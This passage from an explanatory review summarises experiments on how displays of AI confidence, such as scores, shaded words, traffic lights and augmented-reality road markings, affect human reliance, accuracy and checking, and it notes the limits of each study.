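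Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by giving half of the participants a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status. This made no significant difference, perhaps because leaving the fact out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

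Nine more participants saw a chart of how each fact influenced the prediction, but no confidence score. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did the people who saw neither the chart nor a score. The sample is tiny, but the result gives designers no reason to expect such a chart to reveal when a prediction is uncertain.

A larger experiment, reported in *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2020), also found no gain in accuracy from showing confidence. The 286 online participants tried to name the subject of each of 24 images. Some received one or five suggestions from an image-recognition network, with or without a bar showing its confidence in each.

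| | No suggestions | One, no bar | One, with bar | Five ranked, no bar | Five ranked, with bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label correct | 25% | 46% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Participant's own confidence | 63% | 71% | 66% | 73% | 73% |

The suggestions helped a great deal, but the confidence bar made no significant difference to accuracy. With five suggestions, people could already see from the order which answer the network ranked highest. The accuracy measure may also have hidden part of any effect. A participant who correctly described the white wall behind a nail got no credit for an exact match, and the bar could not show which object the researchers had in mind.

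### When a language model shows its doubts

A language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much more certain than others, so a designer has to choose what the displayed confidence refers to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three choices. Its 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the prepared answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against, with a score on each. A third saw individual words shaded more deeply the lower the probability the model had assigned them. A control group saw the answer alone. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

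| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Shading words significantly increased agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0% across all questions. The increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so people relied on the model more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. One possible reason is that readers took the unshaded words as confirmed. But a word's probability measures how predictable the wording was, and the words in a false sentence can be highly predictable.

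People given the argument diagram checked less than the control group. They followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. (The paper gives several inconsistent figures for link clicks, all in the same direction.) They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers, presumably because the checking seemed to have been done already. The diagram contained both arguments and scores, so the experiment can't show which of them caused these effects. Such a display could be harmful if an operator's independent check is the main protection against a wrong action.

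None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard and that language models often give overconfident scores. A low uncertainty score on a wrong answer is worse than no score, because it gives the reader a reason to stop checking. The choice of questions may have added to the problem, since a model that is calibrated on ordinary questions can look overconfident when researchers choose questions so that half of its answers are wrong.

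Expressing doubt in words has had better results in some studies. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and co-authors in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites work by Kim and co-authors and a study by Xu and co-authors as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability matters because readers can't use a phrase to distinguish between answers if the model adds it to every one.

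Users can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so greater confidence is not a sign of success either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small experiment on explanations, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw its answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, while their confidence went up. Many must have rejected correct advice. Each additional point of confidence they had before seeing the AI's answer lowered the odds that they would accept a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

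### Warnings that usually come to nothing

A calibrated warning of a small risk will usually not be followed by a failure. If a car's display turns red whenever the chance of failure reaches 2%, a driver who has seen 50 such warnings has a 36% chance of never having seen a failure. The driver may conclude that the display is broken, even though it is working correctly. Kunze and colleagues mention this cry-wolf effect.

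The simulator studies can't show how quickly operators stop paying attention to displayed uncertainty. In the heartbeat experiment, the first critical fog ended in a real emergency, and drivers in the belt experiment met one dangerous vehicle after another. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure because repeated failures would be unrealistic, but they say that even one in 20 minutes is more than a real car would have. They also cite evidence that people who watch a visual uncertainty display for a long time begin to miss changes in it.

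Raising the threshold would produce fewer warnings, but it would also remove some that could have been useful. A designer can instead have the display update without an alert and interrupt the operator only when their answer is worth the interruption, as in the earlier calculation for asking questions.

### Percentages, words, colours and maps

No format has worked best in every comparison. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customer emails by choosing from eight standard replies that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the correct reply second for two of the ten emails, and the formats had opposite effects in those two cases.

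| | Score and colour of the wrong reply, ranked first | Score and colour of the correct reply, ranked second | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| Another email | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

In one email, the red light apparently discouraged people from choosing the correct reply. In the other, two yellow lights made them compare the replies for themselves, while people with numbers tended to pick the reply with the larger number. A colour scale hides the difference between 0.57 and 0.43 and exaggerates any difference that crosses a boundary. Over all ten emails, people with numbers got 92% correct and people with traffic lights got 91%, and their workload didn't differ significantly. The researchers tested nine emails separately, and none of the differences would remain significant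 after a strict correction for nine tests. The experiment had no group without uncertainty information, so it can't show that either format helped.

The evidence that frequencies such as "8 times out of 10" are better than percentages is inconclusive, according to Markus and colleagues, who cite work by Cao, Liu and Huang. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies because of their reputation for being easier to understand, but didn't compare them with percentages. Words are easy to read but imprecise, like "the tiger is probably on the left" in the earlier example.

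Graded signals need an order that people recognise without a legend. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, asked 46 people to sort three versions of a marking projected onto the road. Almost everyone produced the same order when the versions differed in colour hue (a consistency score of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1). Scores were far lower for the width of the marked lane (0.57) and for the blurring of markings that showed uncertainty about the distance ahead (0.59). Earlier research had found blurred edges to be among the clearest signs of uncertainty on maps, so a symbol that works on one display may fail on another. The participants sorted the markings by urgency rather than uncertainty, because people in the pilot studies had struggled with the idea of system uncertainty. Nobody drove with these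 displays, so the experiment did not test which signals lead to better takeovers.

A spatial display, such as the belt's sweep between two lanes, is the natural choice when the uncertainty is about where something is. Few studies directly compare spatial displays with numbers. In *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), a pilot study, 18 people planned routes for an underwater vehicle over a contour map of uncertainty in the depth data. The way the map showed the uncertainty affected how often people redrew their routes. That finding is useful for designing such maps, but the study doesn't show that a map leads to better routes than a number or a plain warning.

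### From volunteers to trained operators

Almost all of these participants were new to the system they used. The heartbeat group had 30 to 40 minutes of practice, and the census workers had 20 training cases. An operator who works with one machine for years will learn some of its weaknesses without any display, and may also know things that the machine doesn't. The online workers had no such extra knowledge. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to be more useful when the operator does have it, but they didn't test this. The lack of a gain in joint accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of results for, say, an engineer who knows the building where the robot is lost.

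The effects measured in simulators could be smaller in real use, where attention drifts during long shifts, failures are rarer, and a display that was new and always accurate in a 20-minute test becomes familiar and is sometimes wrong. Participants also risked little, since nobody can be hurt in a simulator and the census workers earned five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. The drivers who tested the belt were nearly all young men with technical training. It is reasonable to expect a well-timed signal to direct a professional's attention too, but not to add the same number of seconds.

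Kunze and colleagues cite several studies in aviation and the military in which uncertainty information improved performance. The cadets in the earlier robot experiment also became more selective when they saw the robot's confidence. These results are encouraging for professional use, but they don't replace testing with a team's own people, machine and workload.

It is hard to test on ordinary work whether an uncertainty display helps operators reject wrong recommendations, because a good system makes few mistakes. If a system is right 98% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain only about 20 wrong recommendations. Suppose operators follow 10 of 20 wrong recommendations without the display and 6 of 20 with it. That difference could easily be chance. To get enough cases, a team would have to plant errors in a training simulator. It would also have to count how many correct recommendations operators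 reject.
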